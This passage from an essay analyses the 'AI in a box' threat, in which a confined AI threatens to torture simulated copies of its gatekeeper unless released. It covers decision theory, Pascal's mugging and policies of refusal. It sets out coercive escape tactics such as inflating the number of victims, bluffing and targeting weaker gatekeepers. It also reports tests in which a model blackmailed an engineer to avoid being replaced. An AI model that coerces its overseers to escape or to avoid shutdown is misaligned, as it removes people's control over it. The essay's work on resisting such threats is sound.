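The same reader applied this reasoning to a case without a threat. In this case, pressing a button makes a machine simulate a vast number of people, each deciding whether to press the button on a similar machine. Anyone who presses it can infer that the original person did too, and that he himself is almost certainly simulated. The builder could program the simulations so that, five minutes later, a window appears in mid-air in front of each simulated person, or so that each one wins the lottery or gets a ten-thousand-year afterlife. A follower of EDT might then press the button in the hope that he is already in a simulation that will give him such a reward.

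The flesh-and-blood builder would press the button and get nothing, but most of the people who pressed it would get the afterlife, because the machine would have created them to receive it. A defender of EDT can point to them as evidence that pressing the button is good news. Under CDT, pressing did not cause any of them to get the afterlife, because the builder had already decided to give it to everyone in the simulation.

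## Whether the AI could and would carry out the threat

The last section assumed that Dave was certain the AI was telling the truth. A real gatekeeper would have only text on a screen from a machine with an obvious motive to lie. Without Armstrong's assurance that the AI is trustworthy, Dave has to ask whether the machine has enough computing power to run the copies, whether the AI knows enough about him to make them, whether it would torture those that refuse, and whether the copies could feel it. His credence p is the product of his credences in these four claims, each assuming the earlier ones are true. If those credences were, say, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, p would be 0.001, and with three million copies the expected badness of refusing would be 3,000 units.

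The supposition matters because the claims are connected. If Dave learned that the machine could run three million human minds, he would realise he had badly underestimated it, and he should find it easier to believe that the AI could also work out what was in his head. If this raised the second figure from 0.1 to 0.5, p would be 0.005 and the expected badness 15,000 units. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of many such claims as though they were unrelated will get a p that is too low.

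### Computing power

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of simulating a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Their figure depends on how much detail matters. A model of when each neuron fires would need about 10^18 calculations a second, and a model of the electrical activity inside each neuron about 10^22. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain at the tasks it performs, but this is an easier goal than reproducing a particular person. A high-end AI chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, and the newest can do several times more. At 10^15 per chip, running the copies at the speed of ordinary life would take this much hardware:

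| What the AI simulates | Calculations per second for one copy | Chips for one copy | Chips for three million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to match the brain's abilities | 10^15 | 1 | 3 million |
| When each neuron fires | 10^18 | 1,000 | 3 billion |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million | 30 trillion |

An AI with less hardware could run the copies more slowly or one after another, but Dave could switch it off long before it finished. With just enough hardware to run one copy at ordinary speed, it would need more than 28 years to simulate the five minutes before the threat for three million copies, and three billion years to torture them all as threatened.

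The AI could make the threat with a single simulated copy of Dave, the gatekeeper, which is enough to lower his credence that he is the original to one half. But with only one copy, under causal decision theory, he should refuse unless he thinks one person's torture would be worse than the AI's escape.

Dave can use what he knows about the hardware even if he is a copy and the room around him is the AI's invention, because a copy's memories match the original's. If Dave remembers installing a machine with a hundred chips, the original Dave did install one, and the copies are impossible unless the AI has found a much more efficient way to run them. For the same reason, Elga's Dr. Evil could trust his memory of installing the brains in vats.

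The AI might have found a way to run copies of Dave with less computing power than estimated. The estimates are for programs that imitate the brain's parts, and nobody knows the smallest program that would think and feel as Dave does. But the more shortcuts the AI takes, the less its copies resemble a brain, and the weaker the functionalist argument that they can suffer. So if Dave becomes more confident that the AI could run millions of these simplified copies, he should be less confident that they would feel anything.

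### What a conversation reveals

In Armstrong's story, the AI has talked with Dave twice, the first time for only a few seconds. One reader was impressed that it could learn enough through a text terminal to build a conscious simulation of him. Another compared this to compressing a film into a few hundred bytes.

A rough calculation supports them. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter. If Dave types five letters a second, he reveals about five bits a second. His brain has at least 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, so at one bit per synapse he would have to type for more than 600,000 years to describe them all. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers only about a billion bits,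 but even that much would take Dave about six years of typing without a break.

The AI doesn't have to learn everything from Dave. It may already know a great deal about human brains in general. Because 33 bits of information are enough to pick out one person among eight billion, it could identify him from a few minutes of conversation. It could learn much more from his emails and published writing, if it has them. But these sources wouldn't include what he dreamed last night or what his childhood bedroom smelled like, so the AI would have to make those things up.

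Dave can't prove he isn't a copy by recalling a private memory, because a copy with an invented memory would find that memory just as convincing. But if the AI had to invent most of each copy's past, probably none of the copies feels exactly as Dave does. He can still wonder whether he is one of them, but the indifference principle no longer implies that he almost certainly is.

The missing information hardly weakens the threat to the copies. A simulated man with an invented childhood suffers as much under torture as one with an accurate childhood, and the AI could make such people without knowing anything about Dave.

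A brain scan would give the AI far more information, but nobody can yet take one in enough detail. Hospital scanners can make out features about a millimetre across, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but they made it from thin slices of a dead fly. Dave has about 86 billion neurons, and that method can't be used on him while he is alive.

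### What the AI would gain from torture

Suppose that the AI can do everything it claims. If Dave refuses, the AI has to decide whether to torture three million people. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people typically threaten to do things they would rather not do when the time comes. For example, a parent who threatens to turn the car around doesn't want to miss the holiday either.

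Game theorists represent this problem as a sequence of moves. Dave first chooses whether to release the AI. If he refuses, the AI chooses whether to torture the copies. Suppose the AI values its freedom at 100 points and loses one point if it tortures the copies, because it could use the computing power for something else. Suppose also that Dave would rather release the AI than see the copies tortured.

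A pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. One such pair is for Dave to release the AI and for the AI to torture the copies if he doesn't. Dave does better by releasing the AI than by refusing and having the copies tortured, and the AI gets its 100 points without having to torture anyone. But if Dave did refuse, the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, called subgame perfection, that rules out such plans. Each side's plan must be best from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. After a refusal, the AI gets minus one point if it tortures the copies and zero if it doesn't, so it leaves them alone. Dave can foresee this, so he refuses.

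This reasoning also applies to a copy's refusal. The copy could never have released the AI, and the original can't observe the copy's torture, so it doesn't change the original's mind. The reader who saw no dilemma in Armstrong's story left this step out of the argument. A kidnapper, by contrast, can send the family a recording and ask again. The AI could print a record of the torture, but it could just as easily make one up.

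The argument depends on what the AI values. If it enjoys cruelty or wants revenge, it gains something by torturing people who refuse. If it neither gains nor loses by torturing them, it has no reason to choose either way, and the game doesn't determine what it will do. An AI that has already bound itself to carry out the threat no longer has a choice to make. A later section discusses this possibility.

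The AI might also want a reputation for keeping its word if it expects to threaten other gatekeepers. Selten showed in 1978 that this motive can disappear. If the AI will face exactly ten gatekeepers, it has no reputation to protect after the tenth refuses, so it won't punish that refusal. The tenth gatekeeper knows this and refuses whatever happened to the ninth, so punishing the ninth achieves nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier gatekeeper, back to the first. But in 1982 David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that the result can reverse if gatekeepers think there is even a slight chance that the AI enjoys punishing people. An AI that doesn't enjoy it may then benefit from punishing early refusals so that later gatekeepers give in. This works only if later gatekeepers can find out what happened to the copies, and a confined AI would have difficulty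 showing them.

### Bluffing

An AI that couldn't make the copies could still send the same threat, and Dave would be just as frightened if he believed it. How much the threat should change his mind depends on whether an AI that could make the copies is more likely to send it than one that couldn't.

Suppose Dave begins with a credence of 0.001 that the AI can make the copies. If an AI with this ability would send the message half the time, and one without it a quarter of the time, his credence should roughly double, to about 0.002. If both are equally likely to send it, his credence should not change. This calculation counts only the AI's message as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, Dave's own existence would also be evidence that the copies exist.

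The threat may even be evidence that the copies don't exist. One reader pointed out that an AI able to run millions of accurate simulations of Dave could test arguments on them until one worked, so it might never need a threat. Another suspected that an AI that powerful could escape without help. If an AI able to run the copies would send the threat only 10% of the time, and one that had run out of better ideas would send it 40% of the time, Dave's credence in the copies should fall from 0.001 to 0.00025.

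An AI that had really made three million working copies of Dave could easily show that it had an accurate model of him. It could predict the next ten things he would say, print the predictions in a sealed envelope and let him check them afterwards. This wouldn't show that the model could feel. If the AI doesn't offer such a test, Dave has another reason to suspect that it is bluffing.

### Threats that AI systems have made in tests

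AI systems far less capable than Armstrong's have already made threats under test conditions. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the language model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports tests set at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude Opus 4's values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. In the test, blackmail was its only way to improve its chances of survival. When it had other options, it strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers.

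Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for the same model and zero for every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some runs where a newer model didn't blackmail anyone or mention a test, the tool still produced phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". However, the tool sometimes makes things up.

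The artificial setting could also have made the earlier results worse. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the training research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that the model took the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4, another model in the same family, behaved worse when they gave it a name other than Claude.

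These results make it easier to believe that an AI would threaten someone to get its way, but not much easier to believe that it has any copies. The models made threats even though none of them could simulate a human being, which is what Dave should expect if AI systems commonly resort to threats when they have no better option. Carrying out the blackmail would also take far fewer resources than simulating three billion years of torture, since sending an email takes almost none.

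### When more victims outweigh more doubt

Dave might conclude that p is one in a billion. With three million copies, the expected badness of refusing would be 0.003 units, far less than the harm of releasing almost any dangerous AI. But the AI could reply that it will make more copies.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) gave this problem its name. In it, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means raising to a power, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

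The story is almost certainly false, but Yudkowsky argues that its probability can't be nearly as small as the number of victims is large. He considers a formal version of the rule that simpler explanations are more probable, in which each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis roughly halves its probability. But 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, so adding it to the story makes the program only slightly longer. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability falls.

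Armstrong's AI could use the same method with ordinary numbers. Suppose Dave gives a credence of one in a billion to its claim that it will torture a million copies, and halves his credence each time it adds a zero to the number. Every extra zero multiplies the victims by ten and divides p by two, so the expected number of victims is five times as large:

| Copies the AI claims, N | Dave's credence, p | Expected badness of refusing, p × N × T |
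|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 units |
| 10^12 | About 1 in 64 billion | About 16 units |
| 10^18 | About 1 in 4 trillion | About 240,000 units |
| 10^24 | About 1 in 260 trillion | About 3.8 billion units |

If L is 100 million units, Dave should refuse when the AI claims 10^21 copies and release it when the AI claims 10^22. He believes the second claim less than the first, but the AI only has to add a zero to make it. He knows that no computer on Earth could simulate so many people, but the AI can answer that Earth is itself part of a simulation, run on a much larger machine. Dave may think this absurd, but the expected badness will keep growing unless each extra zero makes the claim about ten times less believable to him.

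*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a version with a reward instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has the powers he claims and will keep any promise he makes. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal expects to gain 100 days for the one he loses, and he hands over the wallet. He puts no upper limit on value, doesn't mind risk, and counts a distant day as much as a near one. Every number in the story is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity can't explain his mistake.

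Baumann (2009) objected that the mugger names the reward only after Pascal names a probability, so the mugger can choose a reward large enough to outweigh whatever figure Pascal gives. Pascal should have insisted on hearing the offer first and believed a large offer less than a small one. This is good advice, but it only helps if his credence falls fast enough as the offer grows. In the table above, Dave knows the size of each threat before he sets his credence, and he still gives in.

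Most people are sure that Pascal should keep his wallet. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation. He worried about what would happen if somebody built an AI that simply followed it.

### The price of refusing the mugger

One way out is to set a limit on how bad anything can be. Suppose Dave measures the badness of n people's torture as

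B × n/(n + B),

where B is one billion units. For small numbers this makes little difference, and the torture of a million people still counts for 999,001 units. But no number of victims can reach a billion units, so when p is one in 260 trillion, the expected badness of refusing is less than 0.000004 units. The AI can add as many zeros as it likes.

The drawback is that people beyond a certain number hardly count. The torture of a billion people is 500 million units bad on this scale, and the torture of a second billion adds only another 167 million. A victim therefore matters less because other people are suffering elsewhere. If the universe contains infinitely many people in agony, and Dave counts all of them, the limit has already been reached and nothing he does can make things worse. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* raises the same difficulty about pleasure. An immortal being that valued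 pleasure only up to a limit might one day reach that limit and then have no reason to do anything, even eat. It is also hard to set a limit low enough to stop the mugger but high enough that ordinary disasters still seem important.

Dave could instead ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. People treat many everyday risks this way. But *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes how to exploit someone who does this. Its example is a friend who treats any chance of one in twenty or less as zero. You offer him a bet on a twenty-sided die. If it lands on any number from 1 to 19, you pay him a penny, and if it lands on 20, he pays you a fortune. He thinks he can't lose, plays again and again, and is soon ruined. The same bet works against someone with a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

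In Armstrong's story, ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also lead Dave to release the AI. Suppose he is convinced that the three million copies exist. By the indifference principle, his chance of being the original is one in 3,000,001. That is below his threshold, so he treats it as zero and releases the AI to save himself, even if he thinks its escape would be 100 million times as bad as one person's torture. Under causal decision theory, that small chance of doing enormous harm was his only reason to refuse. A gatekeeper who ignores small probabilities when they favour the AI has to explain why he doesn't ignore this one.

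In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the more people someone claims to be able to hurt, the less we should believe the claim. In a world where one person decides the fate of a trillion others, hardly anybody is in that position, so you are very unlikely to be that person. If Dave's credence is inversely proportional to the number of people the AI claims to control, p × N stays the same however many copies it mentions, so claiming more copies does not strengthen the threat. For example, if his credence is one in a billion for a million copies, p × N is always 0.001.

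*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* defends this proportional rule against a steeper one. If Dave's credence in a threat to torture N copies were 1/N², a single threat to torture a thousand copies would have an expected harm of 0.001 units, while ten separate threats to torture a hundred copies each would have a total of 0.1 units. The AI could make itself a hundred times more persuasive by dividing one threat into ten. Under the proportional rule, dividing the threat makes no difference.

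But the penalty also applies to claims that seem reasonable. If humanity survives for many centuries, what people do about climate change today may affect trillions of others. A strict penalty would put the chance of this at about one in trillions before anyone looked at the evidence, which seems far too low. Yudkowsky later objected that someone who applied the penalty to numbers like 3^^^^3 could never change his mind. Even if the mugger tore open the sky to demonstrate his powers, that evidence would be much too weak to overcome the penalty. Dave would therefore ignore a real threat on that scale, however strong the AI's evidence was.

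A penalty like Hanson's helps against the threat to the copies, but Dave may not need it against the threat to the gatekeeper. If he decides based on what his own answer causes and uses the self-sampling assumption with the narrow population, extra copies make almost no difference to his choice. Under the self-indication assumption, extra copies weaken his reason to refuse, so the penalty helps against this threat too.

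Another common answer is that some other being may be just as likely to torture 10^24 people if Dave *does* release the AI. One reader of Yudkowsky's post noted that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause endless suffering in some larger world, but nobody avoids typing it, because not typing it might be just as dangerous. Another replied that the mugger has at least said what he will do, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

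This answer works only if the possibilities cancel almost exactly. In the last row of the table, the expected badness of refusing is 3.8 billion units. If the opposite danger is 90% as likely, the difference is still 380 million units, more than L. Dave would need a reason to think that the two probabilities differ by less than about 3%, and nobody can estimate them that precisely.

The gatekeeper may have reason to think that releasing the AI might well lead to more torture than refusing. An AI that threatens to torture people for its own ends is dangerous, and it would have far more computing power outside the box. But his decision would still depend on tiny probabilities of enormous harm, and these would favour release again if the AI could offer even slightly better evidence that it would behave well once free.

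Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every answer to such cases has an unwelcome consequence. They imagine someone close to death who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and makes it only slightly less likely. After 50,000 exchanges, her chance of living any longer is less than one in 10^21.

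If she accepts every exchange, she is reckless in the same way as Pascal. If she thinks she should stop somewhere, then at some point she must turn down ten times as much life to avoid a tiny extra risk, which seems too timid. Her only other choice is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means her preferences have no consistent order. A gatekeeper who limits how bad things can be or ignores small probabilities has chosen to be timid. Many people will think that drawback is worth accepting to keep the AI in its box.

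The problem can arise without any claim of magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He claims no special powers and relies on plausible facts about how many people may live in the future and on the minute chance that an everyday act will affect them. Refusing Armstrong's AI only because its story is fantastic does not answer his argument.

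*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story after Pascal has lost his wallet. A friend, Arnauld, advises him to allow for mistakes in his expected value calculations, and they discuss how far this could help him plan for future muggings. Dave has a particular reason to worry about such mistakes, because he can't tell a credence of one in 260 trillion from one ten times smaller. In the table above, that difference alone would reduce the expected badness of 10^24 copies from 3.8 billion units to 380 million. The AI also chooses the number in its threat, so if it knows where he is likely to overestimate a danger, it can exploit his error. This gives him a reason to trust his calculation less at the terminal than elsewhere.

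## Why a known policy of refusal could prevent the threat

So far, Dave has had to decide how to respond to a threat the AI has already made. Yudkowsky's answer to Armstrong starts earlier, when the AI is deciding whether to make the threat. Yudkowsky said that he would always press the reset button and that an AI able to simulate him would know this, so he concluded that he would never face such a threat. His argument doesn't depend on pressing the button quickly, since the AI could have tortured the copies before he reached it.

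### The argument from prediction

Yudkowsky's reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that can make accurate copies of a gatekeeper can predict how he will answer a threat.
2. An AI makes a threat only if it expects to gain by it.
3. An AI gains nothing by threatening a gatekeeper who will refuse.
4. Therefore, an AI that can make accurate copies of a gatekeeper won't threaten one who will always refuse.

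The AI's ability to simulate Dave makes its threat frightening, but in this argument the same ability protects him if he has a policy of refusal, meaning a standing disposition to reject any demand backed by a threat. The conclusion doesn't depend on whether the copies can suffer or on how likely Dave is to be one. It also doesn't imply that refusing is best once the AI has made the threat.

An AI with a perfect copy of Dave can easily predict him by running the copy through the conversation and reading what it types. But an AI might be able to simulate people who suffer without being able to simulate Dave accurately. If it knows only that 70% of people give in to such threats, it will expect Dave to give in too, however firm he is. He could announce that he will refuse, but someone who would give in could say the same. An AI that can neither predict Dave nor simulate anyone may well threaten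 him, but it can't carry out the threat. The remaining danger comes from AIs that can simulate millions of conscious people but know little about the gatekeeper.

Even a good predictor can't be completely sure what Dave will do, so the AI has to weigh its chance of success against what it would lose by failing. Suppose, as in the previous section, that it values its freedom at 100 points and loses 20 points if Dave resets it. If it thinks he will give in with probability q, a threat is worthwhile when 100q is greater than 20(1 − q), that is, when q is more than one in six. If Dave would only walk away, and the AI would lose just one point in wasted effort when a threat failed, it should threaten him whenever q is more than about 1%. Because Yudkowsky's policy includes pressing the button, it deters threats much better than merely saying no. Most of this advantage disappears if the AI expects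 its builders to delete it anyway.

Another reader, who promised to destroy the AI, got a joking reply in which the AI apologised for mistaking him for Dave and asked him to send Dave back. As the joke suggests, a person who firmly refuses protects himself, but the AI can wait for someone weaker. If ten people can each release it, and each has an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one gives in is about 65%. Everyone with access to the AI therefore needs the policy of refusal to keep it confined.

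The policy also has to cover threats to harm other people. One reader pointed out that the AI could threaten to simulate people who are very similar to Yudkowsky but don't press the button. He would have little reason to fear that he was one of them, but he might still want to save them. If the AI predicted that he would give in for their sake, it would have a reason to threaten him.

### If the threat comes anyway

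Suppose Dave knows that he is a firm refuser, and the message appears on his screen all the same. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the AI either predicts badly or isn't acting for gain. Here is how the message might change Dave's mind about what kind of AI he is facing, with illustrative figures:

| Kind of AI | Credence before the message | Chance that it threatens a firm refuser | Credence after the message |
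|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts well and acts for gain | 90% | 0.1% | About 2% |
| Predicts badly | 9% | 50% | About 88% |
| Predicts well and threatens regardless of gain | 1% | 50% | About 10% |

The threat's arrival suggests that the AI is probably incompetent. An AI that has misjudged Dave so badly probably has no accurate copies of him, so he is less likely to be a copy. But the threat also raises his credence in the worst case, an AI with accurate copies and no interest in gain, from 1% to about 10%. Such an AI might be cruel, or it might have bound itself to make the threat whatever it predicted, a possibility that the next section takes up.

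Dave can reason this way only if he is right about his own firmness. If he reads the threat and feels himself wavering, the simplest explanation for the message may be that the AI predicts well and expects him to give in.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument using a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it herself. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts the victim will pay. The program then sends the victim a letter.

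Under CDT and EDT, someone who receives the letter should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program. People who follow either theory would have been better off if they were the kind of people who refuse, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that such people would pay in advance to bind themselves to refusing.

Under FDT, the victim should ask what would have happened if her decision procedure led to refusal in this situation. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never have started the program. She should therefore refuse even if she receives the letter, and because the blackmailer can predict that refusal, the letter is never sent.

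Real predictors make mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer always identifies people who would pay, but has a small chance of mistaking a refuser for one of them. A policy of paying then costs $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance of a mistake:

| Chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying | Better policy |
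|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Equally good |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

So refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is right about refusers more than 99.9% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT recommends refusing when the blackmailer's error rate is 0.09% and paying when it is 0.011%. But at 0.011%, refusing would cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

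Even a predictor who is right 99% of the time, like the one in their version of Newcomb's problem, would not meet this standard. Refusing is the better policy only if the chance that the predictor misjudges a refuser is lower than the sum demanded divided by the damage threatened. If the threatened damage is $1 million, that limit is one in ten when the blackmailer demands $100,000, but one in a million when she demands one dollar. The case for a policy of refusal is therefore strongest when giving in is expensive.

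### The same calculation for the gatekeeper

In Armstrong's story, the AI demands its release, which costs L, and threatens damage of N × T. Let y be the chance that it threatens a gatekeeper who would give in, and let r be the chance that it threatens one who would refuse and then tortures the copies. Counting everyone's suffering, a policy of giving in has an expected harm of y × L, and a policy of refusing has an expected harm of r × N × T. Refusing is the better policy if

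r × N × T < y × L.

Take a million copies, with T at one unit and L at 100,000. If Dave fully believes a threat that the AI has already made, giving in does less harm, because N × T is ten times as large as L. But before the AI decides whether to threaten him, the better policy depends on how well it can tell the two kinds of gatekeeper apart:

| | AI that predicts well | AI that predicts badly |
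|---|---|---|
| Chance that it threatens a gatekeeper who would give in, y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it threatens a refuser and tortures the copies, r | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm from a policy of refusing | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected harm from a policy of giving in | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Better policy | Refuse | Give in |

The right-hand column assumes that the AI carries out every threat Dave refuses. But once Dave has refused, an AI that misjudged him usually has nothing to gain from torturing anyone. If it threatened 20% of refusers but tortured copies in only 10% of those cases, r would be 0.02. The expected harm from refusing would then be 20,000 units, and refusing would again be the better policy.

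The possibility of a bluff is a reason to refuse. An AI with no copies of the gatekeeper can't hurt him for refusing, so it adds nothing to r, but it can still make the threat and be set free if he would give in. He could decide to give in only if the AI proved that it had the copies. That would protect him from most bluffs, but it would also give him a reason to avoid seeing any proof. One reader of Armstrong's post resolved to run away from anyone who offered evidence of being able to simulate him.

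As the AI threatens more copies, its predictions have to be more accurate for refusal to be the better policy. With a million copies, r has to be less than a tenth of y, and with a billion, less than a ten-thousandth. Choosing a policy therefore runs into Pascal's mugging again, unless r falls as fast as N rises. It might, because r includes Dave's doubt that the AI could run so many copies. If the AI never made a mistake about refusers, r would be zero and refusing would be the better policy however many copies it threatened.

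If L is greater than N × T, Dave doesn't need this argument, because he already has good reason to refuse even if he believes the AI completely.

### Whether a good policy makes the act rational

Now suppose the AI has misjudged Dave, and the threat is real. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the merits of a policy are then irrelevant. In his example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, but not infallibly. The victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't discourage future blackmailers. A follower of FDT refuses because someone who refuses would probably not have received the demand. "You are being blackmailed," Schwarz answers. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He thinks it would be insane not to pay, but admits neither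 side can prove its case from neutral premises.

His example is less damaging to FDT than it looks, because the payment is only one dollar. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the break-even chance of a mistake is one in a million. Against a predictor who misjudges one refuser in 10,000, a policy of refusing costs $100 on average and a policy of paying costs at most a dollar, so FDT also recommends paying. The disagreement is about cases where the predictor is accurate enough to make refusal the better policy but still makes a mistake.

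If 10,000 people would pay in Mechanical Blackmail, they all receive the letter and lose a total of $10 million. If another 10,000 would refuse, and each has a 0.09% chance of being mistaken for a payer, an average of nine receive the letter and lose a total of $9 million. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares count the 9,991 refusers who never received the letter as part of the case for refusing. Schwarz thinks that the luck of those refusers gives the other nine no reason to ruin themselves.

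Schwarz agrees that a disposition to refuse can be useful. An engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime would have to consider which situations its dispositions would get it into, as well as how it would behave in them. But he denies that an act is rational just because it comes from a useful disposition.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers someone who can bind herself before the prediction. If she binds herself to take one box, she turns her future self into an automaton that carries out her plan. Making the arrangement was rational, and she will end up with one box, but she won't have decided to take it when the time came. The same would be true if Dave asked a colleague to ensure that he could only refuse. Both sides can recommend that arrangement when the policy inequality favours refusal. They disagree about what a gatekeeper should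 do if he never made it and now wishes he had.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the blackmail victim should act as he would have committed himself to act beforehand. A follower of functional decision theory who has received the blackmailer's letter wouldn't want to switch to causal decision theory just long enough to pay, because a decision procedure that allowed such exceptions would attract blackmail. Schwarz can accept that such a procedure would attract blackmail and still reply that this letter has already arrived.

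He also suggests that a victim can get the benefits of refusal by caring about more than money or safety. If the victim is proud enough to prefer exposing the blackmailer to paying her, even if it ruins him, he should refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Dave's copies would inherit his pride. With a million copies and L at 100,000, and counting only the effects of his own answer, Dave expects about one unit of harm from refusing and 0.1 from releasing the AI. Under CDT, he should therefore refuse if he counts giving in as more than 0.9 units bad in itself. This would take a great deal of pride, since one unit is a thousand years of torture.

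A defender of FDT objected that this changes the problem instead of solving it, since the original victim cared only about the losses described. The objection is fair if the question is what such a victim should do, but weaker if the question is whether people need FDT to resist blackmail, because many people do hate giving in to threats.

A disposition that helps with one predictor can hurt with another. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the chooser would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but those who would take one box in the ordinary problem get only $1,000, while the others get $1,001,000. Similarly, an AI might torture copies of everyone it expected to refuse a threat, without threatening anyone, and a policy of refusal would then cause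 the torture it was supposed to prevent.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. By that standard Newcomb's Revenge is unfair, because the demon rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no important difference, since in both cases the demon rewards a disposition. One reader of his post replied that people often reward trustworthiness they detect in others, and that demons who punish it are rare. For the gatekeeper, the answer depends on which AIs he is likely to meet. If many of them punish refusers without making demands, his policy leads to harm that the inequality leaves out.

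Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and nothing he does can change that. A defender of FDT replied that the man should be compared with one whose father had followed CDT, and who would never have been born. As in the dispute about the letter, the defender compares whole lives under each theory, while Schwarz asks what a man who already exists has to gain.

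To apply FDT, Dave also has to work out what the AI would have done if his decision procedure had given a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Dave has to suppose that a fixed calculation has a result it doesn't have, and Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false supposition. If the AI predicts Dave by running an exact copy of him, it seems clear enough that its prediction would have changed with his answer. If it guesses from his age, job and nervous manner, it is much less clear how far its guess depends on his reasoning, and so how much his policy contributes to deterring the AI.

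### When the person deciding may be the prediction

A commenter defending FDT gave a different answer to Schwarz, who assumes that the person reading the blackmailer's letter is the real victim. The commenter argued that the description also fits the blackmailer's prediction, in which an imagined victim reads an imagined letter. If the victim would refuse, the scene probably takes place only in the prediction, where his refusal saves the real victim from blackmail.

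In his comments, Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. This seems right for ordinary blackmail. Another commenter pointed out that someone can predict that a nervous man will pay just by looking at his posture, without creating a second conscious person. A victim who wonders whether he exists must exist, because otherwise he couldn't wonder.

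But a conscious model would give the victim a real reason for doubt. Suppose the blackmailer predicts perfectly by running one, showing it the letter, and sending the real letter only if the model pays. Suppose also that the model cares about the real victim's money. CDT can then recommend refusal, because the model's answer causes the blackmailer to act. What it recommends depends on what the reader of the letter expects others in his position to do:

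- If he expects them to refuse, he should conclude that he is the model, since the real victim would never have received the letter. Paying would cause the blackmailer to send it, and the real victim would refuse and lose $1,000,000. He should therefore refuse.
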